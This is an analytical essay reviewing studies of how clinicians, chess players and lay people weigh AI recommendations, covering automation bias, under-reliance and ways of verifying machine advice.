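*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examined how much radiologists adjusted their assessments in response to an AI system's predictions. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without the predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the predictions did not consistently do so. Compared with an ideal reader who correctly combines the AI's information with their own, the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight, as Yaniv's students did with advice. They also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

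The second error is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist starts out thinking pneumonia as likely as not, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that makes the odds four to one in favour. The AI reports the same odds. If the two had relied on separate evidence, the combined odds would be sixteen to one, a probability of 94%. If both responded only to the same shadow, the odds are still four to one, or 80%. A radiologist who makes both errors can therefore be too slow to accept a correction and too reassured by agreement. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these errors, it would usually be better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI's prediction.

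Effort may also lead experts to reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which online participants made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI system. The advice was always appropriate, but participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the series went on. The researchers attribute this decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own view. The decline was smaller when the system advised on only some of the decisions. The participants' expertise was self-reported, but Wolczynski and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which more experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

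However, people who know more are sometimes easier to convince. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) had 57 master's students in computer science assess reports on security threats. The students disagreed more often with recommendations attributed to an AI than with those attributed to a human expert, but students with more security expertise tended to agree more. Students who disagreed with a recommendation were also the ones who thought it biased, whichever source they believed it came from. Like the listener in Bovens and Hartmann's model, they seem to have taken an unwelcome claim as a sign of a bad source.

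### Strange moves in Go and chess

The best-known example of a machine's choice that looked wrong but was right comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. With move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, though professionals normally chose the third or fourth line at that stage. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

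A player who had received move 37 as a recommendation would probably have rejected it. But two games later, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo played several more strange moves that were mistakes, and it lost the game. A player who had learned from move 37 to trust the program's strange moves would have accepted these too, and lost.

Experts can sometimes learn what makes an unfamiliar choice good. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal workings for ideas that human games lacked, and chose positions in which the program used those ideas. Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in such positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions that called for the same ideas. All four matched AlphaZero's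 choices more often in the last stage than in the first. The group was small, and practice with unusual positions may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that studying a stronger player's choices can change a grandmaster's sense of what looks right.

Chess and Go make this kind of learning unusually easy. The grandmasters had excellent reason to trust AlphaZero's moves, because it had proved far stronger than any human over many games. Everything relevant to the decision is on the board, so neither side has private information. A game ends within hours with a clear result, and a player can go back to a position and try the other move.

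A doctor has none of these advantages. She can't give the cyclist both doses and compare the results. If he takes 5 mg and has no bleeding, she learns little about whether 2.5 mg would have been better, because most patients on either dose have no serious bleeding in a given year. He may also have told her something that isn't in his record. A machine that is excellent on average may have no track record with patients like him.

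### Telling caution from bias

Defenders of expert judgement have a good reply to much of this evidence. Rejecting a surprising recommendation makes sense when the machine is often wrong or lacks something the expert knows, as long as the expert's expectations are well calibrated. If the cyclist's record still shows last year's weight of 59 kg but the doctor has just weighed him at 66 kg, he meets only one criterion for the reduced dose, and she is right to overrule the recommendation. The clinical histories that helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were also information the machine lacked.

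Health Education England, which was responsible for training NHS staff, defines rejection bias as dismissing an AI recommendation "without due consideration" because it contradicts clinical intuition. The definition concerns how the clinician reached the decision, so a high rate of rejection doesn't prove bias. If two doctors reject an AI's recommendation to reduce a dose, one after finding that the patient's recorded weight is out of date and the other after only a glance at the patient, only the second may be showing rejection bias.

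Rosenbacke (2025) treats false confirmation as a separate error from holding on to a wrong diagnosis and from giving up a correct one. To distinguish these errors, a study has to record the expert's answer both before and after the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues' two measures require. Encouraging clinicians to defer more might stop some of them from holding on to wrong diagnoses, but it would also lead more of them to give up correct ones.

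The study also needs to measure how often the machine is right when it and the doctor disagree, which differs from its overall accuracy. If there are two options and errors are independent, a doctor who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 90% of the time disagree in 26% of cases, and the machine is right in 69% of those. If the doctor is right 95% of the time and the machine still 90%, the machine is right in only 32% of their disagreements, and keeping her own answer is the better default.

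In the dermatologists' experiment that Küper and colleagues report, the AI was right in 71% of its disagreements with the dermatologists. There were only two possible answers, so the dermatologists' first answers were right in the other 29%. They changed their answer slightly less often when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Looking again at the image and the advice raised their accuracy in these cases only from 29% to 32%.

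These percentages, calculated from the published counts, look more like a failure to tell right advice from wrong than like well-placed caution. But the researchers decided when the AI would be right, so the 71% reflects the study's design, not a real system's performance. Whether the dermatologists were unreasonable depends on what they had reason to believe about the AI's accuracy, so a study should control and report that. Their first answers had also been wrong in every case where the AI was right, so many of those lesions probably looked misleading.

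The most informative design would vary accuracy and plausibility separately, as the four apixaban cases do. Experts would receive right and wrong recommendations that were equally far from their first answer, with the machine's accuracy known and any information it lacked recorded. A cautious expert would reject more of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones. An expert reacting only to unfamiliarity would reject both equally often, and would reject more of each as the distance grew. The Shannon experiment varied resemblance but included no unsafe recommendations. Yaniv's third experiment varied both distance and accuracy, and the more knowledgeable students showed some of each tendency. However, they were estimating historical dates, with advice they believed came from other students.

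## The case for checking accuracy directly

When experts judge advice by whether it looks right, they accept some bad advice and reject some good advice, though they could often have tested it instead. On this view, an expert should test a recommendation if she can do so with reasonable effort, and otherwise consider how often the machine has been right in similar cases. Her impression may help her choose which recommendations to test first, but it shouldn't decide whether she accepts them.

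### One dose, checked in several ways

Judging by plausibility alone, the doctor would accept the reduced dose of apixaban for the 91-year-old woman. If she checked the dosing criteria, she would find that the patient meets only one of them and should get 5 mg.

Now suppose the patient's creatinine result is three months old, and a new blood test gives 1.6 mg/dL, which is above the cut-off. The patient meets two criteria after all, and 2.5 mg is the right dose. The doctor found the correct rule by looking up the criteria, but she needed a new measurement to find out that the creatinine result was out of date.

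| Check | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the source | Opening the dosing criteria, or reading a court opinion that a brief cites | Whether the source exists and supports the recommendation | Whether the source is right, and whether the facts of the case are |
| Making an independent measurement | Repeating a blood test, or taking a biopsy | Whether the machine had the right facts, and sometimes whether its answer is right | Whether the recommendation follows from the facts |
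| Verifying a proof or running a test | Checking each step of a proof, or running a program on sample inputs | That a conclusion follows from its assumptions, or that a program works on the inputs tried | Whether the assumptions or inputs match the real problem |
| Consulting a track record | Comparing the machine's past doses with the criteria | How often the machine is right in cases of that kind | Whether it is right this time |

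A track record gives no information about the individual patient, so its usefulness depends on which past cases it covers. Suppose the machine chose the right dose for 950 of 1,000 earlier patients, but for only 68 of the 100 whose values were close to a cut-off. The 91-year-old woman belongs to that smaller group, so the doctor should expect an accuracy of 68% for her, not 95%.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

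*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that a machine's explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Its standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the machine together do better than either would alone.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze, where the machine has to determine whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the machine also draws its path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science where finding a solution can take an enormous amount of time but checking a proposed one is quick. The check can only confirm that a path exists, because a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't rule out another path.

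A small change to the question can make the same kind of explanation useless. If the maze has three exits and the machine names the closest, seeing the path to that exit hardly helps, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two to check the answer. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit if the machine drew the shortest path to each exit.

Most explanations in experiments instead show which factors influenced the machine's answer, for example by highlighting words in a film review. Fok and Weld give two reasons why these explanations seldom help. A machine can be wrong for a believable reason, in which case the explanation doesn't expose the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead the person to reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem from scratch.

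They support the argument by sorting 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanations did not let people verify the answer. Complementary performance, in which people and machines together outperform either alone, was absent in 21 of these. In the other three, people achieved it just as well with only the machine's answers and confidence scores. All five tasks with verifiable explanations, which included trivia questions and mazes, showed complementary performance.

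Such a clean split deserves some suspicion, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when they could already see how each study had turned out. There were also only five successes, and many of the tasks needed no professional training.

The logic is still strong, because even a poor machine can help when its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person called Avery who sorts images into 1,000 categories and gets 80% right on her own. Her machine is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let her recognise every correct answer. She accepts those and does the rest herself:

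0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Her accuracy rises to 82%. A machine that is wrong nine times out of ten would be useless to her if she couldn't check its answers.

Checking still takes some knowledge. Fok and Weld draw on research into how groups agree on an answer, which found that members who can't solve a problem must at least know enough to recognise a correct solution. The 91-year-old woman's daughter could compare her mother's three values with the three cut-offs if the machine displayed them side by side, but she couldn't work out which values mattered or notice that an old blood test needed repeating.

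### When people bother to check

People don't always use a check that is available to them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) explain that people weigh effort against benefits when they choose whether to do a task alone, verify the machine's answer or accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. The researchers therefore expect people to verify more often when verifying becomes easier compared with the alternatives, or when a right answer is worth more.

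They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants who were not specialists. The participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the suggested path, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. Among people who saw no path, over-reliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. Showing the path reduced over-reliance only in the hard mazes, where it saved the most work. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one. In later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a highlighted line instead of a written list of turns. They also accepted fewer when correct answers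 earned them more money.

Mazes are a favourable test of this account because anyone who traced a wrong path would see it run into a wall, whereas a doctor could read an explanation carefully and may find no such clear sign of a mistake.

The trade-off can be put as a rough rule, which is simpler than the researchers' own account. If a check catches every error, it is worth making when

q × L > c

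where q is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, L is the harm that the check would prevent and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a doctor would give up ten hours of her time to prevent one wrong prescription, and the machine is wrong in 5% of cases. A check is then worth up to 30 minutes. Looking up the apixaban criteria takes about one minute, so she should always do it. If a check took an hour, she would do better to accept the recommendation.

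But the doctor can act only on her own estimate of q, which depends on how plausible the recommendation looks. If the smaller dose seems so obviously right for the 91-year-old woman that the doctor puts the chance of an error at one in 1,000, she thinks a check is worth only 36 seconds of her time and skips it. The clinicians who said they would open an explanation only when they disagreed with the machine would make the same mistake. To avoid it, the doctor would have to make quick checks routinely, even when she sees no need for them.

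### Do explanations replace checking?

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence when it is easy to reach. They asked 208 non-expert online participants to assess eight claims of the kind that fact-checking websites investigate. The language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. Half its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another reasons for the model's level of certainty, and a third saw neither.

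Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, about 10 to 28% of people clicked on them. Warren and colleagues think the difference is partly because opening the documents took less effort, which fits the cost-benefit account. However, every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved their decisions.

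Explanations reduced checking. Among participants who saw no reasons, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw reasons. Yet the type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used wrong verdicts. The reasons quoted or summarised the documents, so some participants may have found what they needed without opening both.

Participants who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence more, but the correlation was small (−0.29), and either could have caused the other. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", while another trusted the AI less when its verdict contradicted the evidence. Participants rated their trust only at the end, so the data can't distinguish between these two explanations. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment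 and reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and reliance from it, so the two texts count as one study.

Some participants judged the evidence by how it looked. The researchers had removed the names of the sources to avoid bias, and people tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format and language. Some took statistics as a sign of credibility. A doctor who follows a link to an unfamiliar study and accepts it because it contains a lot of numbers has checked that the source exists, but she is still relying on plausibility to decide whether it is right.

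A small study of professionals suggests that explanations have a similar effect. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff wore eye-tracking glasses while they tried a prototype that suggested changes to a ward's shift plan. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, and four were nurses. A rule-based program used forecasts of staffing needs to produce the suggestions, such as giving a nurse the day off. Participants reviewed six suggestions without reasons and six with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

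| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of viewing time on the suggestions and any reasons | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share of viewing time on the schedule | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Mean number of suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced independent verification, because they drew participants' viewing time away from the schedule and participants seem to have found them reassuring. The data fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Participants still spent nearly two thirds of their viewing time on the schedule, and any extra text takes up some attention. A planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" may also need less time with the schedule because they know where to look. The study did not score suggestions as right or wrong, so it can't show whether looking less at the schedule led to worse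 decisions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do part of the check. A proof in ordinary prose needs expert readers, who can be fooled. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration in June 2026, warning that a proof can look convincing and still contain an almost invisible error.

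Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with proofs that its AI system had generated. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company helped to write the proofs in Lean. A mathematician who doubts one of these results can have a computer check the proof instead of judging whether the argument is convincing. She still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, because Lean can confirm a proof of something slightly different from what the manuscript claims. Without a formal proof, experts must read the whole argument, and until they do, its polish is weak evidence that it is right.

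Automatic checking also makes frequent failure tolerable. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that write proofs in Lean on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Their best system solved nine, or about 2.5%. A doctor could not work with an adviser that failed this often, but a mathematician can, because Lean rejects faulty proofs before she spends time on them.

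### When a check is slow, late or impossible

Few professions have anything like Lean, and checking sometimes takes as long as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of an AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list takes about as much effort as estimating the total oneself. Research ideas take far longer to check. The researchers in Si and colleagues' experiment needed an average of 103 hours to try one out. The law can require that an expert be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but this doesn't make the review quicker.

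In other cases the right answer comes too late or never. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Even a known outcome may not show whether the advice was good. Fok and Weld describe two applicants with identical records. A machine makes the same prediction for both, but one repays and the other defaults. The prediction was right for one applicant and wrong for the other, though the bank had no way to tell the two cases apart.

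They therefore propose to judge reliance by whether the expert followed whichever was more likely to be right, her own judgment or the machine's. An expert who is right 60% of the time should defer to a machine that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the machine turns out to be wrong and the over-reliance rate would count her deference against her.

This makes the machine's track record important, but an expert who always follows the machine can't be more accurate than the machine alone. To do better, the expert must know where the machine tends to fail. Fok and Weld mention photographers who let the camera choose the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it makes mistakes.

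Such detailed records are hard to build. If a machine has been right for all 20 previous patients who resemble the present one, its true error rate among such patients could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 similar patients without a mistake. Deciding which patients count as similar also requires expert judgement.

Ferrario suggests that users could rely on certificates from auditors and regulators. But a certificate may cover different patients or an older version of the system. Seeing a system's record may also have little effect on people. Rollwagen and colleagues showed shift planners how some of the previous month's forecasts compared with the actual outcomes, but this did not significantly improve the planners' trust or their confidence in their decisions.

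### When the right answer is an expert's opinion

The most basic objection is that the "right answer" may itself be an expert's judgement. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 observing how managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital, most of them practising radiologists, evaluated five machine-learning tools. The tools' developers had reported high accuracy for all five, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them.

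Developers measured accuracy by comparing each tool's output with "ground truth", a set of labels meant to be correct. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* traces the term to the use of aerial and satellite images, where it could mean a direct measurement on the ground. In radiology, it often means what one or more radiologists thought an image showed. A high score then shows that the tool agrees with those radiologists, including when they are wrong.

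How much this matters depends on whether there is another way to find the correct answer. One tool estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists do this by comparing the X-ray with a reference atlas, but they use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give different answers on different days. No further test would reveal the true value. By contrast, a biopsy can show whether a suspicious area on a mammogram is cancer.

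The hospital's own trials had the same problem. The managers took the average of two senior radiologists' estimates as the correct bone age. In the trial of a tool that flagged urgent chest X-rays, they decided to count an enlarged heart as normal, which changed how many cases the tool moved up the queue. A tool that disagreed with the hospital's labels might have been wrong, or its developers might have followed a different standard. One manager wondered whether the local radiologists had learned to make the diagnosis differently.

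Some failures were obvious from the output. The managers saw a tool meant to outline brain tumours include "half the scalp" and miss important parts of the tumour, despite its high published score.

A doctor may have good reason to distrust a high accuracy figure if it was measured against other radiologists' opinions. Her disagreement with the tool is then partly a disagreement with those radiologists, and she may have the patient's history or earlier scans that they never saw. If the figure was measured against biopsy results, she needs strong evidence to set it aside.

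## Whether expertise protects against wrong advice

An expert who can't check a recommendation in time has to rely on what she already knows. Experiments have produced mixed results on how well that knowledge protects her when the recommendation is wrong. In one, wrong advice hardly changed how often primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases correctly. In three others, doctors, including some specialists working in their own field, did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice. The doctors may have differed less than these results suggest, because the researchers set different tasks and measured different things.

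### Skin photographs shown to lay people, students and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three groups with different amounts of medical training in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. (A different Xu team compared physicians' ratings of language models with benchmark scores.) *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main figures for lay people as the preprint. The more detailed results below come from the preprint.

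The 623 lay participants each decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. The 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average, had a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed their three most likely diagnoses in order, knowing nothing else about the patient. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. The 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians.

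The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four displays. One showed only the AI's answer and its confidence. The other three also showed either a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or written reasons.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote those reasons, but the diagnoses came from separate image classifiers that the researchers had trained. They sent GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the diagnosis briefly, listing only criteria it was certain of. Its reasons for wrong diagnoses were therefore in the same style as its reasons for right ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the reasons sound more confident.

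About half the participants gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and answered again. The others saw the advice together with the photograph, then reconsidered after it had disappeared. Only the first group's initial answers show what people thought without AI, so the changes in accuracy reported next come from that group.

Lay participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI's help. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

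| Display | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

With every display, a wrong recommendation did more harm than a right one did good, and the advice helped people overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. Both effects were larger with written reasons than with the bare answer. Neither difference was significant by itself, but the gap between the two effects was significantly wider with written reasons. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written reasons would help lay people overall whenever the AI was right more than about 61% of the time, and the bare answer would help above about 63%.

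One photograph showed an irregular but harmless mole that the classifier had called a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues say that the written explanations seldom included invented features, but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay person would struggle to notice the difference.

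### Why the physicians had little accuracy to lose

The physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, whichever display they saw, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice and describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author, who explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch bad explanations.

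The accuracy figures can't establish that expertise protects against wrong advice, because people who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, whereas the lay participants could have lost about 70.

Switching to a wrong answer also affects accuracy differently in the two tasks. Lay participants had only two options, so anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have given up a right one. A physician, however, might type "psoriasis" for a photograph of Lyme disease, then change it to "atopic dermatitis" because the AI recommends it. She has accepted wrong advice, but her accuracy stays the same because her first answer was also wrong.

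An experiment of this size could easily miss physicians giving up right answers after wrong advice, because they had so few right answers to lose. About half of the 153 physicians answered before seeing the advice, and each received two wrong recommendations on the four main conditions, or roughly 150 in total. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with the right diagnosis in only about 18 of those cases. Lay people who saw written reasons gave up roughly 30% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, assuming they were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest. At that rate, the physicians would have lost five or six right answers in total, or one or two for each of the four displays, and their accuracy would have fallen by about 3.5 points.

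A better test would measure how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis, but the preprint reports only changes in accuracy. The researchers recorded each physician's diagnoses in both rounds and say they will share the data, so someone could calculate the rate without a new experiment.

Other figures suggest that many physicians kept their own diagnosis first, whatever the AI recommended, and added the AI's below it. The AI was right about four times out of five, so copying it would have more than doubled their first-choice accuracy of 33%. But they did use its advice, as their three diagnoses included the right one 16.1% of the time without AI and about 60% with it. With AI, the right diagnosis was in second or third place in about a quarter of cases.

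That is a reasonable way to treat advice of unknown quality, and it protects a first choice that happens to be right. But a physician who treats every recommendation this way isn't telling right advice from wrong. The behavior also fits poorly with the lead author's explanation, since the diagnosis these physicians had in mind was usually wrong.

Written reasons helped physicians least, raising first-choice accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the answer alone, though the difference could be due to chance. But they seemed to help physicians judge their own performance. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the more confident ones also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), while without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08).

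### Students and physicians on the same task

Medical students are a fairer comparison for physicians than lay people are, because they diagnosed the same kinds of photographs. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was also right. After adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who said they knew more about skin disease.

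A physician labeled deferential did not necessarily defer to the AI. One who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three in four chance of getting all her wrong-advice cases wrong, and the researchers would then give her that label. A physician who knows more is less likely to receive it, even if she also ignores the AI completely.

The comparison therefore suggests that people who know more are more likely to be right when the AI is wrong. That is a benefit of expertise, but it doesn't show that physicians were better at recognising wrong advice. The same problem affects the finding that deferential physicians were less accurate before they saw the advice, because less accurate physicians are more likely to be labelled deferential.

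The preprint's figures do not show resilience rising steadily with experience, although Columbia's summary claims that it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with participants who had one to three years of medical experience, the share of deferential participants was 16 percentage points lower among those with 10 to 20 years, but not significantly lower among those with five to ten years or more than 20.

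### Doctors who did worse with wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays and advice on them to radiologists and to physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training in doing so. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as coming from an AI.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested radiologists at three levels of experience. They assigned each mammogram, a breast X-ray, a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious the image looks, with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system.

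Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in using AI. In their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians diagnosed patients from written cases with advice from GPT-4o. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in half of the cases.

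| Study | Participants | Task and share of wrong advice | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Melanoma or mole, 12 photographs, 2 with wrong advice | Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.6 to 21.1 points, depending on the display |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | Open diagnosis, 12 photographs, about 2.5 with wrong advice | Wrong advice changed accuracy by about 2 points at most, from a starting level of 11.5% |
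| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists | 8 chest X-rays, 2 with wrong advice | About 90% correct with right advice, 50% with wrong |
| Gaube and colleagues | 127 internal and emergency physicians | The same | About 75% with right advice, 38% with wrong |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 11 inexperienced radiologists | 50 mammograms, 12 with wrong advice | 79.7% with right advice, 19.8% with wrong |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 11 moderately experienced radiologists | The same | 81.3% with right advice, 24.8% with wrong |
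| Dratsch and colleagues | 5 very experienced radiologists | The same | 82.3% with right advice, 45.5% with wrong |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 AI-trained physicians | 6 written cases, 3 with wrong advice in one group | Mean score 84.9% in the error-free group, 73.3% in the other |

The accuracy levels for Gaube and colleagues' study are calculated from figures they report. Each doctor received two wrong recommendations. About 28% of radiologists diagnosed both of these cases correctly, 44% diagnosed one correctly and 28% diagnosed neither correctly, so their average accuracy was 50%. The researchers also report that radiologists did 40.1% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 37.5% better. Those figures fit the rest of their results only if they are read as percentage points.

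Radiologists were more accurate than the other physicians with both right and wrong advice, but the difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice was about as large in both groups, so expertise did not clearly protect against wrong advice. Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* says that over-reliance was more pronounced among physicians with less expertise. This is true in the sense that 42% of them gave wrong answers in both cases where the advice was wrong, compared with 28% of radiologists, but some would have got those cases wrong without any advice.

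The radiologists partly recognised the bad advice. They rated the quality of wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Both groups were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses. Yet the radiologists misdiagnosed half of the cases with wrong advice, much like the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment. Radiologists also rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their accuracy.

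Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas that readers of chest X-rays are known to overlook. A radiologist who doesn't look there will see nothing in the image that makes her doubt the advice.

Dratsch and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that experience protects specifically against wrong advice. With right suggestions, radiologists at all three levels of experience were correct about 80% of the time, so the very experienced ones had no general advantage. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. However, there were only five of them, and they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The first ten suggestions every radiologist saw were correct, which may have encouraged them to trust later ones.

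Qazi and colleagues' averages understate the effect of each wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the affected group had no errors. The adjusted difference between the groups was 14 points. If all of it came from the three cases with errors, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. Every doctor in the trial had received the AI training, so the trial shows that trained doctors remained vulnerable, but not whether the training helped.

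All three studies compare right advice with wrong advice, which makes wrong advice look more harmful than it is. If doctors are right 70% of the time without help, 90% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice, the gap is 40 points, but wrong advice lowers their accuracy by only 20. Xu and colleagues could separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice because they knew what people had answered before getting the advice.

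The physicians in the skin experiment no longer stand out when measured the same way as participants in the other studies. In an adjusted analysis, their accuracy improved by about 35 points more with right advice than with wrong advice when they saw only the answer, and by about 22 points more when they also saw written reasons. Almost all of this gap comes from right advice helping them, although a note in the supplementary material describes it as a drop in performance under wrong advice, which seems to contradict the main text.

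### When the advice comes first

Gaube et al. and Dratsch et al. showed doctors the advice together with the image, whereas the physicians who seemed resilient in the skin experiment had given their own answer before seeing the advice. Clinicians seldom have to record an answer first, so the results from showing the advice and image together may be closer to ordinary practice.

Xu and colleagues tested whether showing the advice first made people more deferential. The share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people when the advice came first, and 19 points higher among physicians who saw written reasons with the answer. The evidence for an effect is thin, although Columbia's summary presents it as a weakness in the protection that expertise gives. After adjustment, the difference among these physicians shrank to 12 points, with a confidence interval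 from 4 points lower to 29 points higher, so there may have been no effect. The differences among lay people weren't statistically significant either. Physicians who saw only the answer were about equally deferential in either order, and the order didn't significantly affect final accuracy in any group.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Who Goes First?*, although their 19 participants were veterinary radiologists reading animals' X-rays. Radiologists who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often than those who saw the findings immediately, whether the AI was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They did not take longer overall.

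Committing to an answer before seeing the advice thus seems to reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance. Both effects were extreme among the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment, who also answered first and seldom changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This protects a doctor whose first answer is right, but it wouldn't help the 91-year-old woman whose doctor would choose 2.5 mg of apixaban before seeing the machine recommend the same dose. It could also make that doctor less willing to switch if the machine recommended 5 mg.

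### Time pressure, trust and years of practice

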